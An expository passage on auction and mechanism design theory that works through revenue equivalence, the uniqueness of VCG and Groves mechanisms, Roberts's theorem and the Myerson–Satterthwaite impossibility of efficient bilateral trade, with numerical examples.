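Truthfulness on average requires only that the average allocation be monotone. Suppose a rival honestly reports a value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller serves a bidder that reports less than 1/2 if the rival's report is below 1/4, and serves a bidder that reports 1/2 or more if the rival's report is at least 1/2. The higher report raises the bidder's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2, so some payments make honesty best on average. For example, the seller can charge 1/8 for any report of at least 1/2, win or lose, and nothing for a lower one. But against a rival report of 0.1, the bidder wins with a report of 0.4 and loses with 0.6, so no payments can make this rule truthful in dominant strategies.

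Myerson concluded that the seller's average revenue depends only on who gets the item in each case and on the utility each bidder expects at its lowest possible value. Two auctions that agree on both earn the same on average, even if their payment rules differ. This result is known as the revenue equivalence theorem.

Consider again two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bidder with the higher value wins both the second-price auction and the first-price auction, where each bids half its value. A bidder with value $v$ therefore wins with probability $\bar{x}(v) = v$ in either, and a bidder with value 0 pays nothing. The formula gives an average payment of

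$$v^2 - \frac{v^2}{2} = \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

In the first-price auction, a bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ and pays $v/2$ if it wins. In the second-price auction, it also wins with probability $v$, and it then pays the losing bid, which averages $v/2$. Its expected payment is therefore $v^2/2$ in both auctions. This averages 1/6 over all values, so the seller's expected revenue from two bidders is 1/3 in either auction.

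The formula can also predict bids. In an all-pay auction, where each bidder pays its bid whether it wins or loses, the bid must equal the average payment. If the higher value wins, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.32, compared with 0.4 in a first-price auction.

The revenue from a single sale can differ a great deal between the auctions:

| Higher value | Lower value | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
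|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 (average) | 1/3 (average) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

First-price revenue never exceeds 1/2, while second-price revenue can be anything up to 1. The standard deviation of second-price revenue is about 0.24, twice that of first-price revenue, so a seller who dislikes risk would prefer the first-price auction. According to the lecture slides *Auction Theory II*, bidders in a first-price auction do not all have to bid at the same time. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, leads to the same bids as a first-price auction. It is fast and needs only one signal, from the winner.

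The reserve price of 1/2 from the earlier example earns 5/12 instead of 1/3, which is consistent with the theorem because the seller sometimes keeps the item. With these bidders, the seller can raise average revenue only by changing who gets the item or by making bidders with the lowest value worse off.

### Conditions for the result

In his Nobel Prize lecture, Milgrom recalled being puzzled that the most celebrated theorems in economics, including revenue equivalence, rest on "deeply unrealistic assumptions". Some of the assumptions of revenue equivalence apply only to its Bayesian version.

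Both versions need a connected range of possible values, because the derivation adds up small steps from 0 to $v$. If a bidder's value could only be 0 or 10, the seller could charge a winner any price from 0 to 10 without violating the inequalities.

The Bayesian version also needs independent values. Myerson gave an example with two bidders who each value an item at either 10 or 100. Both values are 10 with probability 1/3, both are 100 with probability 1/3, and each mixed case has probability 1/6. The seller sells to a bidder with the highest report, at the price it reports. A bidder who reports 10 also takes a bet, paying 30 if the other reports 100 and receiving 15 if the other reports 10.

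A bidder with value 10 expects the other's value to be 10 with probability 2/3, so it breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder with value 100 that reports 10 expects the other's value to be 100 with probability 2/3, so the bet costs it 15 on average. Lying also gives it a 1/6 chance of buying the item for 10 and gaining 90. This is worth 15 on average, which exactly offsets the loss on the bet, so it gains nothing by lying. The seller earns 70 on average, the full value of the item to the bidders, while a second-price auction with the same winners earns only 40.

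If the values were independent, the seller could not take everything, even with only two possible values. The bet would cost an honest bidder and a liar the same on average, and a bidder with value 100 could always gain by reporting 10. Myerson also noted a weakness in the auction: it has another equilibrium, in which both bidders always report 10.

Correlated values do not affect the dominant-strategy version. Its derivation holds the other bidders' reports fixed and makes no use of beliefs about them.

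Finally, the Bayesian version assumes that bidders are risk-neutral. Suppose instead that the two bidders are risk-averse, and each gets satisfaction equal to the square root of its profit. In a first-price auction, each would then bid two-thirds of its value instead of half, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning, and average revenue would rise from 1/3 to 4/9. In a second-price auction, they would still bid their true values, and the seller would still earn 1/3 on average. Risk aversion is one possible reason why Hartline's students bid more than half their values. The dominant-strategy version needs risk neutrality only if the mechanism itself uses lotteries. Otherwise, a bidder faces a fixed price once the others have reported, so its attitude to risk doesn't affect its best report.

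## Why VCG is the only efficient truthful mechanism

When the allocation rule is efficient, the payment formula gives the VCG payments. A seller that wants to allocate efficiently among truthful single-value bidders can therefore change a bidder's payment only by adding a term that does not depend on that bidder's own report.

### Bidders that win or lose

Suppose a bidder's value $v$ can be any nonnegative number. The best total is again $v + W_1$ if the seller serves the bidder and $W_0$ if not, so every efficient rule has the threshold $W_0 - W_1$. By the payment formula, the bidder must then pay exactly $W_0 - W_1$ more if it wins than if it loses, and this difference is the bidder's externality.

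In the small knapsack auction, A's threshold is 4 when B reports 5 and C reports 9. If losers pay nothing, charging A any other price for winning gives A a reason to misreport whenever A's value lies between that price and 4, and the resulting allocation is inefficient. Suppose the price is 5 and A's value is 4.5. A would rather report 3 and lose than pay 5, so the seller serves C for a total value of 9, although serving A and B would give 9.5. If the price is 3 and A's value is 3.5, A gains 0.5 by reporting 6 and winning. The seller then serves A and B for a total value of 8.5, although serving C would give 9.

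### Bidders that receive an amount

The same result holds when a bidder can receive different amounts, as an advertiser does when it buys viewers. Let $W(v)$ be the highest total value the seller can reach when the bidder's value per unit is $v$:

$$W(v) = \max_{x} \Big( v\,x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\,x_j \Big).$$

For any one allocation, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $v$ whose slope is the amount $x_i$ that the bidder receives. $W(v)$ follows whichever line is highest, so its slope at $v$ is the amount the bidder receives under the efficient allocation, $x(v)$. The slope is undefined only at the corners where two lines cross, and those do not affect the area. The area under the allocation curve is therefore

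$$\int_0^v x(s)\,ds = W(v) - W(0).$$

Substituting this into the payment formula and cancelling $v\,x(v)$ gives

$$p(v) = W(0) - \sum_{j \ne i} b_j\,x_j(v) + p(0).$$

A bidder with value 0 adds nothing to the total value and can only take up capacity, so $W(0)$ is the highest total value the others could get if the bidder were absent. The payment is therefore the VCG payment plus $p(0)$.

If a seller has 30 viewers to sell and the earlier advertiser has two rivals, one wanting 20 viewers at 5 each and the other wanting 10 at 2 each, the efficient allocation gives the advertiser the same schedule as before, with 10 viewers for a report above 2 and 30 for a report above 5. Without the advertiser, the rivals would get all 30 viewers, worth $100 + 20 = 120$ to them. At a value of 6, the advertiser takes all 30 and leaves the rivals nothing, so its VCG payment is $120 - 0 = 120$, matching the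 payment formula. At a value of 3, it takes only the weaker rival's 10 viewers, which leaves the rivals with a value of 100, so it pays $120 - 100 = 20$.

### What the seller can still choose

When a bidder's value is exactly at its threshold, serving it and leaving it out are equally efficient, so two efficient mechanisms can pick different winners. The choice does not change any bidder's utility, because under VCG that utility is the highest total value minus the highest total the others could reach without the bidder, and neither total depends on how the seller breaks the tie. The seller's revenue is the total value minus the bidders' utilities, so it does not change either.

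The term $p(0)$ makes more difference. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) describes a mechanism due to Bailey and Cavallo that uses this term to return money to the bidders. In a sale of one item to $n$ bidders, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder then receives $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the *other* bidders, so no bidder can affect its own refund. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the winner pays 8, the two highest bidders each get back 5/3, the third gets 8/3, and the seller keeps 2. The mechanism is efficient, truthful and different from VCG, but it is still a Groves mechanism.

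If losers pay nothing and receive nothing, the free term is zero for every bidder that might lose. But the seller could still charge a fixed fee to a bidder that can never lose, for example because there is room for everyone. The two conditions that made $p(0)$ zero earlier also make the free term zero for such a bidder. Brown University's lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) accordingly describe VCG as the only efficient truthful mechanism that is individually rational and does not pay bidders to take part.

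### From all preferences to restricted ones

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that Groves mechanisms are the only efficient truthful mechanisms for a group choosing among public projects. Their proof assumed that people could hold any preferences, or at least any continuous ones. Mark Walker extended the result in 1978 to the narrower set of concave preferences, in which each extra unit of a good is worth no more than the one before.

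The result might not have held for even narrower sets of possible values, because a mechanism then has fewer lies to discourage and more payment rules might be truthful. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, pointed to a precedent in voting theory. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few modest requirements, but the impossibility disappears if voters can hold only certain rankings. Single-value bidders are an extreme case of restricted preferences. A bidder for a painting cannot care which rival gets it, and one number describes the bidder's whole valuation.

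For this one-number case, Holmström gave a derivation of a few lines, which assumes that everything varies smoothly. Let $x(m)$ be the amount the bidder receives when it reports $m$, and let $O(m)$ be the total value of what the others then receive. Truthfulness means that $v\,x(m) - p(m)$ is largest at $m = v$, so its slope there is zero:

$$v\,x'(v) - p'(v) = 0.$$

Efficiency means that the total value, $v\,x(m) + O(m)$, is also largest at $m = v$:

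$$v\,x'(v) + O'(v) = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p'(v) = -O'(v)$, so as the bidder's report rises, its payment must rise exactly as fast as the others' total value falls. Integrating gives the Groves payment, $p(v) = h - O(v)$, where $h$ does not depend on $v$.

Suppose a seller has one hour of advertising time, which many small advertisers would together fill exactly. Their values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 per hour. A new bidder could use the whole hour and values it at 6. The efficient seller gives it the 0.6 hours that would have gone to advertisers with values below 6. Those advertisers value the time at 3 per hour on average, so they lose 1.8 in total, and the new bidder pays that amount. If the new bidder's value were 6.1, it would get 0.01 hours more, taken from advertisers that value time at about 6 per hour, and its payment would rise by about 0.06.

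The derivation fails when the allocation jumps, as it does for a bidder that either wins or loses. Holmström's general proof covers jumps as well as bidders with many private numbers. We can write any payment in the Groves form if we let the term $h$ depend on the bidder's own report, so the proof must show that $h$ does not depend on that report. A truthful bidder's utility is then the highest total value minus $h$.

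Holmström considered two valuations that the bidder might have, joined by a smooth path of other possible valuations. A small step along the path changes the bidder's value for the allocation it currently receives. By the envelope argument, this is the only change that affects the bidder's utility, because its honest report was already the best one, and the only change that affects the highest total value, because the seller's allocation was already the best one. Utility and total value therefore change at the same rate, so their difference, $h$, has a slope of zero almost everywhere along the path. Holmström also showed that $h$ cannot jump, since neither quantity can change by more than a fixed multiple of the step's length, so $h$ is the same at both ends.

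Holmström called a set of valuations "smoothly connected" if such a path joins any two of them. Every convex set is smoothly connected, because it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, so the path can be a straight line. The numbers from 0 upwards form a convex set, and so do the lists of values that a bidder might attach to every package of goods. Suppose a bidder might value one licence at 3, another at 5 and the pair at 9, or might value them at 7, 1 and 8. If every weighted average of these two valuations is also possible, such as 5, 3 and 8.5, then a straight path joins them. The theorem applies if the same is true of every two possible valuations.

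The uniqueness of VCG among efficient truthful mechanisms therefore extends beyond single-value bidders, although the result often appears alongside the payment formula for them. In an auction of many licences where bidders may have any values for packages, an efficient and truthful mechanism must also be a Groves mechanism.

Holmström regarded the theorem as bad news. Groves payments have drawbacks, notably that they need not add up to zero across the group, and the theorem means that a designer usually can't avoid these drawbacks by assuming more about people's preferences. But the theorem also makes later work easier, because anyone looking for an efficient truthful mechanism with some further property needs to search only among the free terms. Mackenzie and Trudeau, for example, studied sellers that decide how much to produce after seeing the bids, and wanted an auction in which no bidder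 would prefer another's outcome. They found that a seller can sometimes share its profit with the bidders and still meet this requirement. When nothing has to be produced, VCG is the only Groves mechanism that meets it.

### Gaps between possible values

The theorem requires each bidder's possible values to form a continuous range. Consider again a bidder whose value can only be 0 or 10, so that any price from 0 to 10 is truthful. If its one rival reports 4, all these prices also lead to an efficient allocation, but only a price of 4 belongs to a Groves mechanism in which losers pay nothing. If the bidder's value could also be 5, a price of 9 would no longer work, because with a value of 5 the bidder would report 0 and the item would go to the rival, who values it at only 4.

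Brown University's notes give an example with more bidders. If all values are whole numbers, the seller can charge a sole highest bidder the second-highest bid plus 1/2. No value can lie strictly between that bid and the price, so no bidder gains by misreporting. Adding 1/3 or 1/4 would work too. In general, if values come in steps of a fixed size, the threshold price can vary by at most one step. If values are in whole cents, the price can vary by at most a cent, so the theorem nearly holds when the steps are small. Wide gaps between possible values leave the seller much more freedom over the price.

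Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025) argue in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* that there are often wide gaps in the range of values a seller considers possible. A seller may know that a developer will bid at least 10 million for rights in San Francisco or in New York, but not in both. It may know that a bidder will either ignore a package or offer at least 5 million for it. The auction format can also create gaps. For example, the Federal Communications Commission, which sells American spectrum licences, has experimented with having bidders click on fixed amounts to stop them from signalling to each other through the digits of their bids.

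A gap in a bidder's possible values matters only if it remains once the others' reports are known. Prasad and colleagues describe an item whose quality the seller does not know, though the seller does know that the bids will be either all close to a high figure or all close to a low one. Before anyone reports, the possible values fall into two separate groups. Once the others have reported, the seller knows which group applies, and the remaining bidder's value lies in an unbroken range, so the theorem holds.

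A seller can profit from knowing which values a bidder could have. Suppose the seller knows that bidder 1 could have any value from 6 to 10, and the rival reports 4. Bidder 1 always wins, and VCG charges it 4. The seller could charge 6 instead, because bidder 1 would accept that price even if its value were only 6. The higher price is still a Groves payment, with a free term of 6 in place of the usual 4. This method, known as the weakest-type mechanism, sets a bidder's payment by comparing the outcome with what would happen if the bidder had its lowest possible value, whereas VCG compares it with what would happen if the bidder were absent. When the possible values have no gaps, no efficient, truthful and individually rational mechanism earns more.

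When a bidder's possible values have gaps, a seller can earn more than under VCG. Suppose bidder 1's value is either 0 or between 8 and 10, and the rival again reports 4. The weakest possible bidder 1 has value 0, so the weakest-type price is 4, the same as the VCG price. But the seller can charge 8 for winning and nothing for losing. This is truthful and efficient, and it earns twice as much from bidder 1.

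Prasad and colleagues give an example with two items, A and B. One rival bids 3 for B and another bids 1 for A. Bidder 1 wants exactly one of the items, and the seller knows that it values that item at 4 or more. Bidder 1 reports a value of 5 for A. VCG charges it 1, the loss of the rival who would otherwise have won A. The weakest-type mechanism charges it 2. Charging it a flat price of 4 for whichever item it reports wanting is also truthful and efficient.

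They then found the best payments for any set of possible values. Within each unbroken piece of the set, Holmström's argument still applies, so payments take the Groves form with one constant. The constants can differ between pieces, within two limits. A piece's constant cannot exceed the lowest total value that any bidder in the piece would produce, or that bidder would lose money. It also cannot exceed another piece's constant by so much that a bidder would gain by reporting a value from that other piece.

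Finding the largest constants within these limits is the same problem as finding shortest routes on a map, where each piece is a place and each limit is the length of a road. In the one-item example, a direct road of length 8 leads to the high-value piece. Another route goes through the piece containing only 0, along two roads of length 4. Both routes have length 8, so the constant is 8 and the winner pays 8. Prasad and colleagues left open how a seller should calculate the road lengths in a large auction.

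### Kinks in a person's values

Even an unbroken range of private information does not guarantee uniqueness if a small change in that information can change a person's value at two different rates. This cannot happen to a single-value bidder, whose value $v\,x$ for an amount $x$ rises steadily with $v$. Holmström gave an example from public decisions in which it does happen, which shows why he required the path between valuations to be smooth.

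Suppose a café owner and a neighbour must choose how loud the café's music should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The neighbour does not mind the music up to some level $x$, which only she knows, and every unit of loudness above that costs her 1. The owner gains 1/2 from every unit. Total value rises with loudness up to $x$ and falls after it, so the efficient level is $x$.

A Groves mechanism gives the neighbour the owner's gain, so it pays her 1/2 for each unit of loudness she allows, plus or minus a fixed sum. Suppose the rate is $r$ instead. If she overstates her limit, she earns $r$ and loses 1 on each extra unit. If she understates it, she gives up $r$ on each unit she withholds. Honesty is therefore best at any rate from 0 to 1, including 0, where she receives nothing. All these rates make the mechanism truthful and efficient, but only 1/2 gives a Groves mechanism.

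At a fixed loudness, the neighbour's value rises one for one with her limit until the limit equals the loudness, and then stays constant. The efficient decision sets the loudness equal to her limit, so it always falls at this kink. The envelope argument requires a single rate of change at the chosen decision, but at the kink any rate from 0 to 1 is consistent with honest reporting.

The set of possible neighbours is connected but not convex. Averaging a neighbour with a limit of 0.2 and one with a limit of 0.6 gives a valuation that loses 1/2 per unit between those levels, which no neighbour in the example has. If all such mixtures were possible, only the Groves rate would remain. The efficient level would be 0.6 for a neighbour who lost slightly less than 1/2 per unit between 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.2 for one who lost slightly more. Only a rate of 1/2 would lead both to report honestly.

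*On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle* (Carbajal, 2010) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for Groves mechanisms to be the only efficient truthful ones. The result requires that the set of possible types is connected (a type is all of a person's private information) and that values do not change too fast as the type changes. The condition is that, at any type where the highest total value changes smoothly, the person's value for the allocation the efficient rule picks at that type must not rise faster just below the type than just above it. The neighbour fails this test, because her value rises at a rate of 1 just below her limit and 0 just above it.

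Kinks in the other direction don't cause this problem. Suppose a firm can use a licence in two ways and values it at the worth of the better use. As its private information changes, its value may start to rise faster when it switches from one use to the other. The highest total value then has the same kind of kink, but it can have such kinks only at a negligible set of types. So, unlike in the neighbour example, the efficient rule can't keep a whole range of types at kinks. Yoon (2020), *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, extends Carbajal's condition to mechanisms that run for many periods while private information changes. The same result holds, with each bidder's value replaced by the discounted sum of its values over time.

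Carbajal and Ely (2012) argue in *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence* that harmful kinks are more than mathematical curiosities. Buyers who dislike losses more than they like equal gains have a kink in their valuations at whatever they regard as normal, and an efficient or profitable rule will often place many of them exactly there.

Carbajal and Ely give the example of choosing a site for a public facility in a square city with two residents, who want to travel as little as possible and whose locations are private. No VCG mechanism here has payments that always sum to zero. But for some efficient rules they found truthful mechanisms outside the VCG family, including one in which nobody pays anything.

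When a facility serves two residents of a single street, any site between their homes minimises total travel, so building at the home of whoever lives further west is efficient. That resident has no reason to lie. The other could change the site only by claiming to live even further west, which would move the facility further from their own home. Under VCG, by contrast, the western resident would pay the distance between the two homes, because the other resident has to travel that far.

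### Payments that are fixed only on average

For mechanisms that are truthful only on average, the efficient rule determines only the average payment for each report. For example, a second-price auction with two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 could charge each bidder an extra amount equal to its own report times (its rival's report − 1/2). An honest rival's report averages 1/2, so the extra charge averages zero whatever the bidder reports. Honest reporting is still best on average, and the item still goes to the bidder with the higher value.

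But the payments no longer take the Groves form, because the extra charge depends on the bidder's own report. A bidder with value 0.8 against a rival with value 0.2 wins and pays $0.2 - 0.24$, so it receives 0.04 along with the item. Against a rival with value 0.7, it pays $0.7 + 0.16 = 0.86$, more than the item is worth to it. If it knew the rival's value, it would do better to report 0 and pay nothing.

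*A characterization of efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (Williams, 1999) states that a bidder who knows its own value but not the others' has the same expected payoff in any efficient mechanism that is truthful on average as in some Groves mechanism. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1997) proves a matching result for any allocation rule and for bidders with many private numbers. It concludes that VCG earns the seller the highest expected revenue of any efficient auction.

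These results imply that every efficient mechanism gives bidders the same terms on average as some Groves mechanism. The designer can still shift payments between outcomes, and in the 1970s Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet used that freedom to make an efficient mechanism's payments sum to zero.

### Giving up efficiency

The number of private values per bidder matters much more once a seller is willing to be inefficient. If each bidder has only one, the seller can choose any monotone allocation rule and find truthful payments for it, but the choice can be very narrow when bidders have many.

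Kevin Roberts proved the main result on this in 1979. Suppose a group chooses among three or more alternatives, and each person may attach any number at all, positive or negative, to each of them. In Mishra and Sen (2010), *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, the theorem takes the following form. If a rule has truthful payments, and every alternative wins for some set of reports, the rule must choose the alternative $a$ with the highest value of

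$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,v_i(a) - \kappa(a).$$

Here $v_i(a)$ is person $i$'s value for alternative $a$, $\lambda_i$ is that person's fixed weight, and $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed handicap for $a$. The weights cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive. Economists call such a rule an affine maximizer. The efficient rule is the case with equal weights and no handicaps.

For example, suppose a city can build an opera house, a school or a park. One resident values them at 6, 1 and 3, and another at 1, 5 and 3. The efficient choice is the opera house, which has the highest total value, 7. If the second resident's values count double, the weighted totals are 8, 11 and 9, and the city builds the school. Groves payments adjusted for the weights make this rule truthful. Each resident receives the weighted value of the decision to everyone else, divided by the resident's own weight, and so wants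 the highest possible weighted total. A city that faces residents with unrestricted values can change the weights and the handicaps, but it can't use any other kind of truthful rule.

Roberts's theorem depends on the values being unrestricted. Mishra and Sen describe a truthful rule for two people and three alternatives, $a$, $b$ and $c$, in which every value lies between 0 and 1. The rule usually picks the highest total after subtracting 1.5 from the total for $a$. But if the first person prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5 and the second prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least 0.5, it picks $c$, even when the second person's preference is much stronger. No choice of weights and handicaps reproduces this rule. Mishra and Sen proved that Roberts's conclusion still holds on bounded ranges like this one if the rule must treat all the alternatives alike, in which case there are no handicaps. *Truthful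 Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, by Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, extends Roberts's theorem to certain other restricted sets of values.

Truthfulness restricts allocation rules for single-value bidders much less than it does in the unrestricted case. Suppose a seller keeps an item if both bidders report less than 1. Otherwise, it sells to bidder 1 if bidder 1's report exceeds the square of bidder 2's, and to bidder 2 if not. A higher report never turns a winner into a loser, so truthful payments exist. When bidder 2 reports 2, 3 or 4, bidder 1 must report more than 4, 9 or 16 to win, and pays that threshold. Under an affine maximizer, equal increases in bidder 2's report would raise bidder 1's threshold by equal amounts, so this rule is not an affine maximizer.

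The rule is also wasteful, since it can sell to a bidder who values the item at 3 when the other values it at 8. But the same freedom also allows monotone rules that a seller might have good reason to use, such as a reserve price or some fast algorithms for filling a knapsack.

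## What efficiency costs in revenue and budget balance

Every efficient truthful mechanism for single-value bidders charges VCG payments plus a term the bidder's own report cannot change. A designer can therefore find out how much money such a mechanism can raise, or whether it can cover its own costs, by checking only VCG with the best choice of that term. If that falls short, the designer must find outside money or give up either efficiency or voluntary participation.

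### The most an efficient mechanism can collect

Krishna and Perry proved that this test works even for mechanisms that are truthful only on average. Their mechanism extends the weakest-type mechanism described earlier to people who would get something by staying out, such as a homeowner who refuses to sell and still has the house. The free term is set so that each person's "most reluctant" type, the one that gains least from joining, gains exactly nothing. In symbols, person $i$ pays

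$$p_i = \underline{W}_i - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j x_j - o_i,$$

where $\underline{W}_i$ is the highest total value the group could reach if person $i$ were its most reluctant type, and $o_i$ is what that type would get by staying out. For a bidder in an auction whose value could be as low as 0, the most reluctant type has value 0, $o_i$ is 0, and the formula gives the usual VCG payment.

The proof compares the generalised VCG mechanism with any other efficient mechanism that people join voluntarily. By revenue equivalence, a person's average gain differs between the two mechanisms by the same amount for all of that person's types. The most reluctant type gains zero on average under the VCG mechanism and at least zero under the other. So every type gains at least as much under the other mechanism and pays no more on average.

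The theorem assumes independent values and an unbroken range of possible values. Krishna and Perry give an example where it fails because the range has a gap. One bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 3, and the other's lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. The seller can run a second-price auction and charge the second bidder an extra 1/6, win or lose, if it reports 2 or more. If its value is 2, it could avoid the fee by reporting 1, but it would then win with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, which lowers its expected profit by the same 1/6. The seller earns more than under VCG, and the item still goes to the bidder who values it most.

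### One buyer and one seller

The best-known use of the test concerns one seller and one potential buyer. Let $c$ be the seller's cost of giving up the item and $v$ the buyer's value for it, each known only to its holder. Trade is efficient whenever $v$ exceeds $c$. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that in general no mechanism can achieve this if both sides join voluntarily and nobody subsidises them.

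Suppose the seller's cost $c$ and the buyer's value $v$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When they trade under VCG, the buyer pays $c$, the lowest value it could have reported and still bought the item. The seller receives $v$, the highest cost it could have reported and still sold. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and someone else has to supply the other 0.4. The deficit when they trade is $v - c$, the whole gain from the trade, because VCG gives each side the full gain. They trade half the time, and $v - c$ then averages 1/3, so the average deficit is 1/6.

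VCG collects the most revenue of any efficient mechanism, so every efficient mechanism needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6. By the revelation principle, this bound applies to every efficient bargaining procedure, with any number of rounds of offers.

For other beliefs about the two values, let $F_S(t)$ be the probability that the seller's cost is below $t$ and $F_B(t)$ the probability that the buyer's value is. The smallest subsidy is

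$$\int (1 - F_B(t))\,F_S(t)\,dt,$$

taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. The expression inside the integral is the probability that a price of $t$ would suit both sides. In the uniform case it is $(1-t)t$, and the area is 1/6.

The impossibility requires the two ranges to overlap. If the buyer's value lies between 2 and 3 and the seller's cost between 0 and 1, a fixed price of 1.5 always suits both. The generalised VCG mechanism also avoids a deficit here, since it charges the buyer 2 and pays the seller 1. The impossibility can also fail when the ranges have gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 leads to a sale exactly when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, which is the only case where a sale is efficient.

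#### The best trade without a subsidy

Without a subsidy, the gains from trade must cover the surplus the mechanism has to leave the buyer and seller so that they report truthfully. In the uniform case, the payment formula implies that this surplus, averaged over completed deals, equals the average of $1 - v$ for the buyer and $c$ for the seller, or $1 - (v - c)$ together. Each deal creates a gain of only $v - c$. The average gap between value and cost across completed deals must therefore be at least 1/2, but under efficient trade it is only 1/3.

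Refusing the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average gap while losing the least gains from trade. If trade requires a gap of at least $g$, the average gap is $(1 + 2g)/3$, which reaches 1/2 when $g$ is 1/4. The best mechanism without a subsidy therefore trades only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. Its gains average 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 available.

A bargaining game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson reaches this limit. Buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. A buyer with value 0.6 therefore offers about 0.48. If the seller's cost is 0.3, the seller asks for 0.45 and they trade. If the cost is 0.4, the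 seller asks for about 0.52 and they don't trade, even though trade would create a gain of 0.2.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered a broker that controls the only channel for trade and maximizes its profit. In the uniform case, the broker offers the buyer a price of $c + 1/2$ and the seller a price of $v - 1/2$, so trade happens only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/2. The table also includes a fixed price of 1/2, which either side can refuse. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under the fixed price, while play in the bargaining game depends on each side's beliefs about the other.

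| Mechanism | When they trade | Average gain from trade | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | $v > c$ | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | Subsidy of 1/6 |
| Split-the-difference bargaining | $v - c \ge 1/4$ | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | None |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | $c \le 1/2 \le v$ | 1/8 = 0.125 | None |
| Profit-seeking broker | $v - c \ge 1/2$ | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | Broker keeps 1/24 |

Krishna and Perry use the result to answer the argument that a government privatising an asset can simply maximise revenue, because the buyers will resell the asset to whoever values it most. Resale of a large asset usually means bargaining between a few parties with private values, and the theorem predicts that such bargaining will sometimes fail. A government that cares about efficiency therefore has reason to get the first allocation right.

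The impossibility also depends on quasi-linear utility. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their willingness to pay depends strongly enough on their wealth. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion are sufficient.

#### Paying for a public good

The same test applies to the street lamp that costs 30 and is worth 25, 5 and 4 to three residents. In Clarke's scheme the residents had to accept assigned shares of the cost, and one of them ended up worse off. If nobody has to take part, each resident instead pays the part of the cost that the other two residents' values do not cover. The first pays $30 - 9 = 21$, the second pays $30 - 29 = 1$, and the third pays nothing because the other two values add up to 30. The payments total 22, which is 8 less than the lamp costs.

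Krishna and Perry show that average VCG payments fall below the project's cost whenever the project is sometimes worth more than it costs. So no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can always pay for the project.

### Making payments sum to zero

In an ordinary auction, the seller keeps the money the VCG mechanism collects. But when a company divides a machine's time among its departments, or a club shares a boat, there may be no seller and no wish to take money from the group. Ideally, payments would then sum to zero.

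Green and Laffont proved that no efficient mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies can always achieve this. With two bidders and one item, the proof takes a few lines. Each bidder pays a free term that depends on the other's report, minus the value the other receives. The two payments sum to zero only if

$$h_1(b_2) + h_2(b_1) = \max(b_1, b_2).$$

If both bidders report 0, their free terms must add up to 0, and if both report 1, they must add up to 1, so these four terms total 1. The same four terms appear in the two cases where one bidder reports 1 and the other 0. The terms must add up to 1 in each of those cases, so the four must total 2. No free terms can satisfy both requirements.

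Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, avoided this result by requiring truthfulness only on average. In their mechanism, each person pays the average loss that their report would cause the others, calculated from beliefs about the others' values. Because this charge depends only on the person's own report, the mechanism can give the money to the others without changing what they want to report.

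Suppose two departments want a machine, and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A department that reports $z$ takes the machine from a rival with a value below $z$, so the rival loses $z^2/2$ on average. Each department pays the other this amount. With reports of 0.8 and 0.4, the first gets the machine and pays 0.32, and the second pays 0.08, for a net transfer of 0.24 from the first to the second. A department with value $v$ that reports $z$ wins with probability $z$, so its expected payoff is $vz - z^2/2$ plus the other's payment. This is largest at $z = v$.

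With a buyer and a seller, the same method gives an efficient mechanism that balances but that some people would refuse to join. They trade whenever $v$ exceeds $c$ and, whether or not they trade, the buyer pays the seller

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

With the fixed amount at 1/4, the mechanism treats the buyer and seller alike. A buyer with value $v$ expects to gain $v^2/2 - 1/12$, which is negative for any value below about 0.41. A seller with a cost above about 0.59 also expects a loss. Changing the fixed amount only moves the loss from one side to the other, because the expected losses of a buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 always add up to 1/6, which equals the VCG deficit.

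If the two could commit before learning their values, both would agree to take part, since each would expect to gain 1/12. Partners drafting a contract about future trades may be in this position, but a homeowner who already knows how much they value the house is not.

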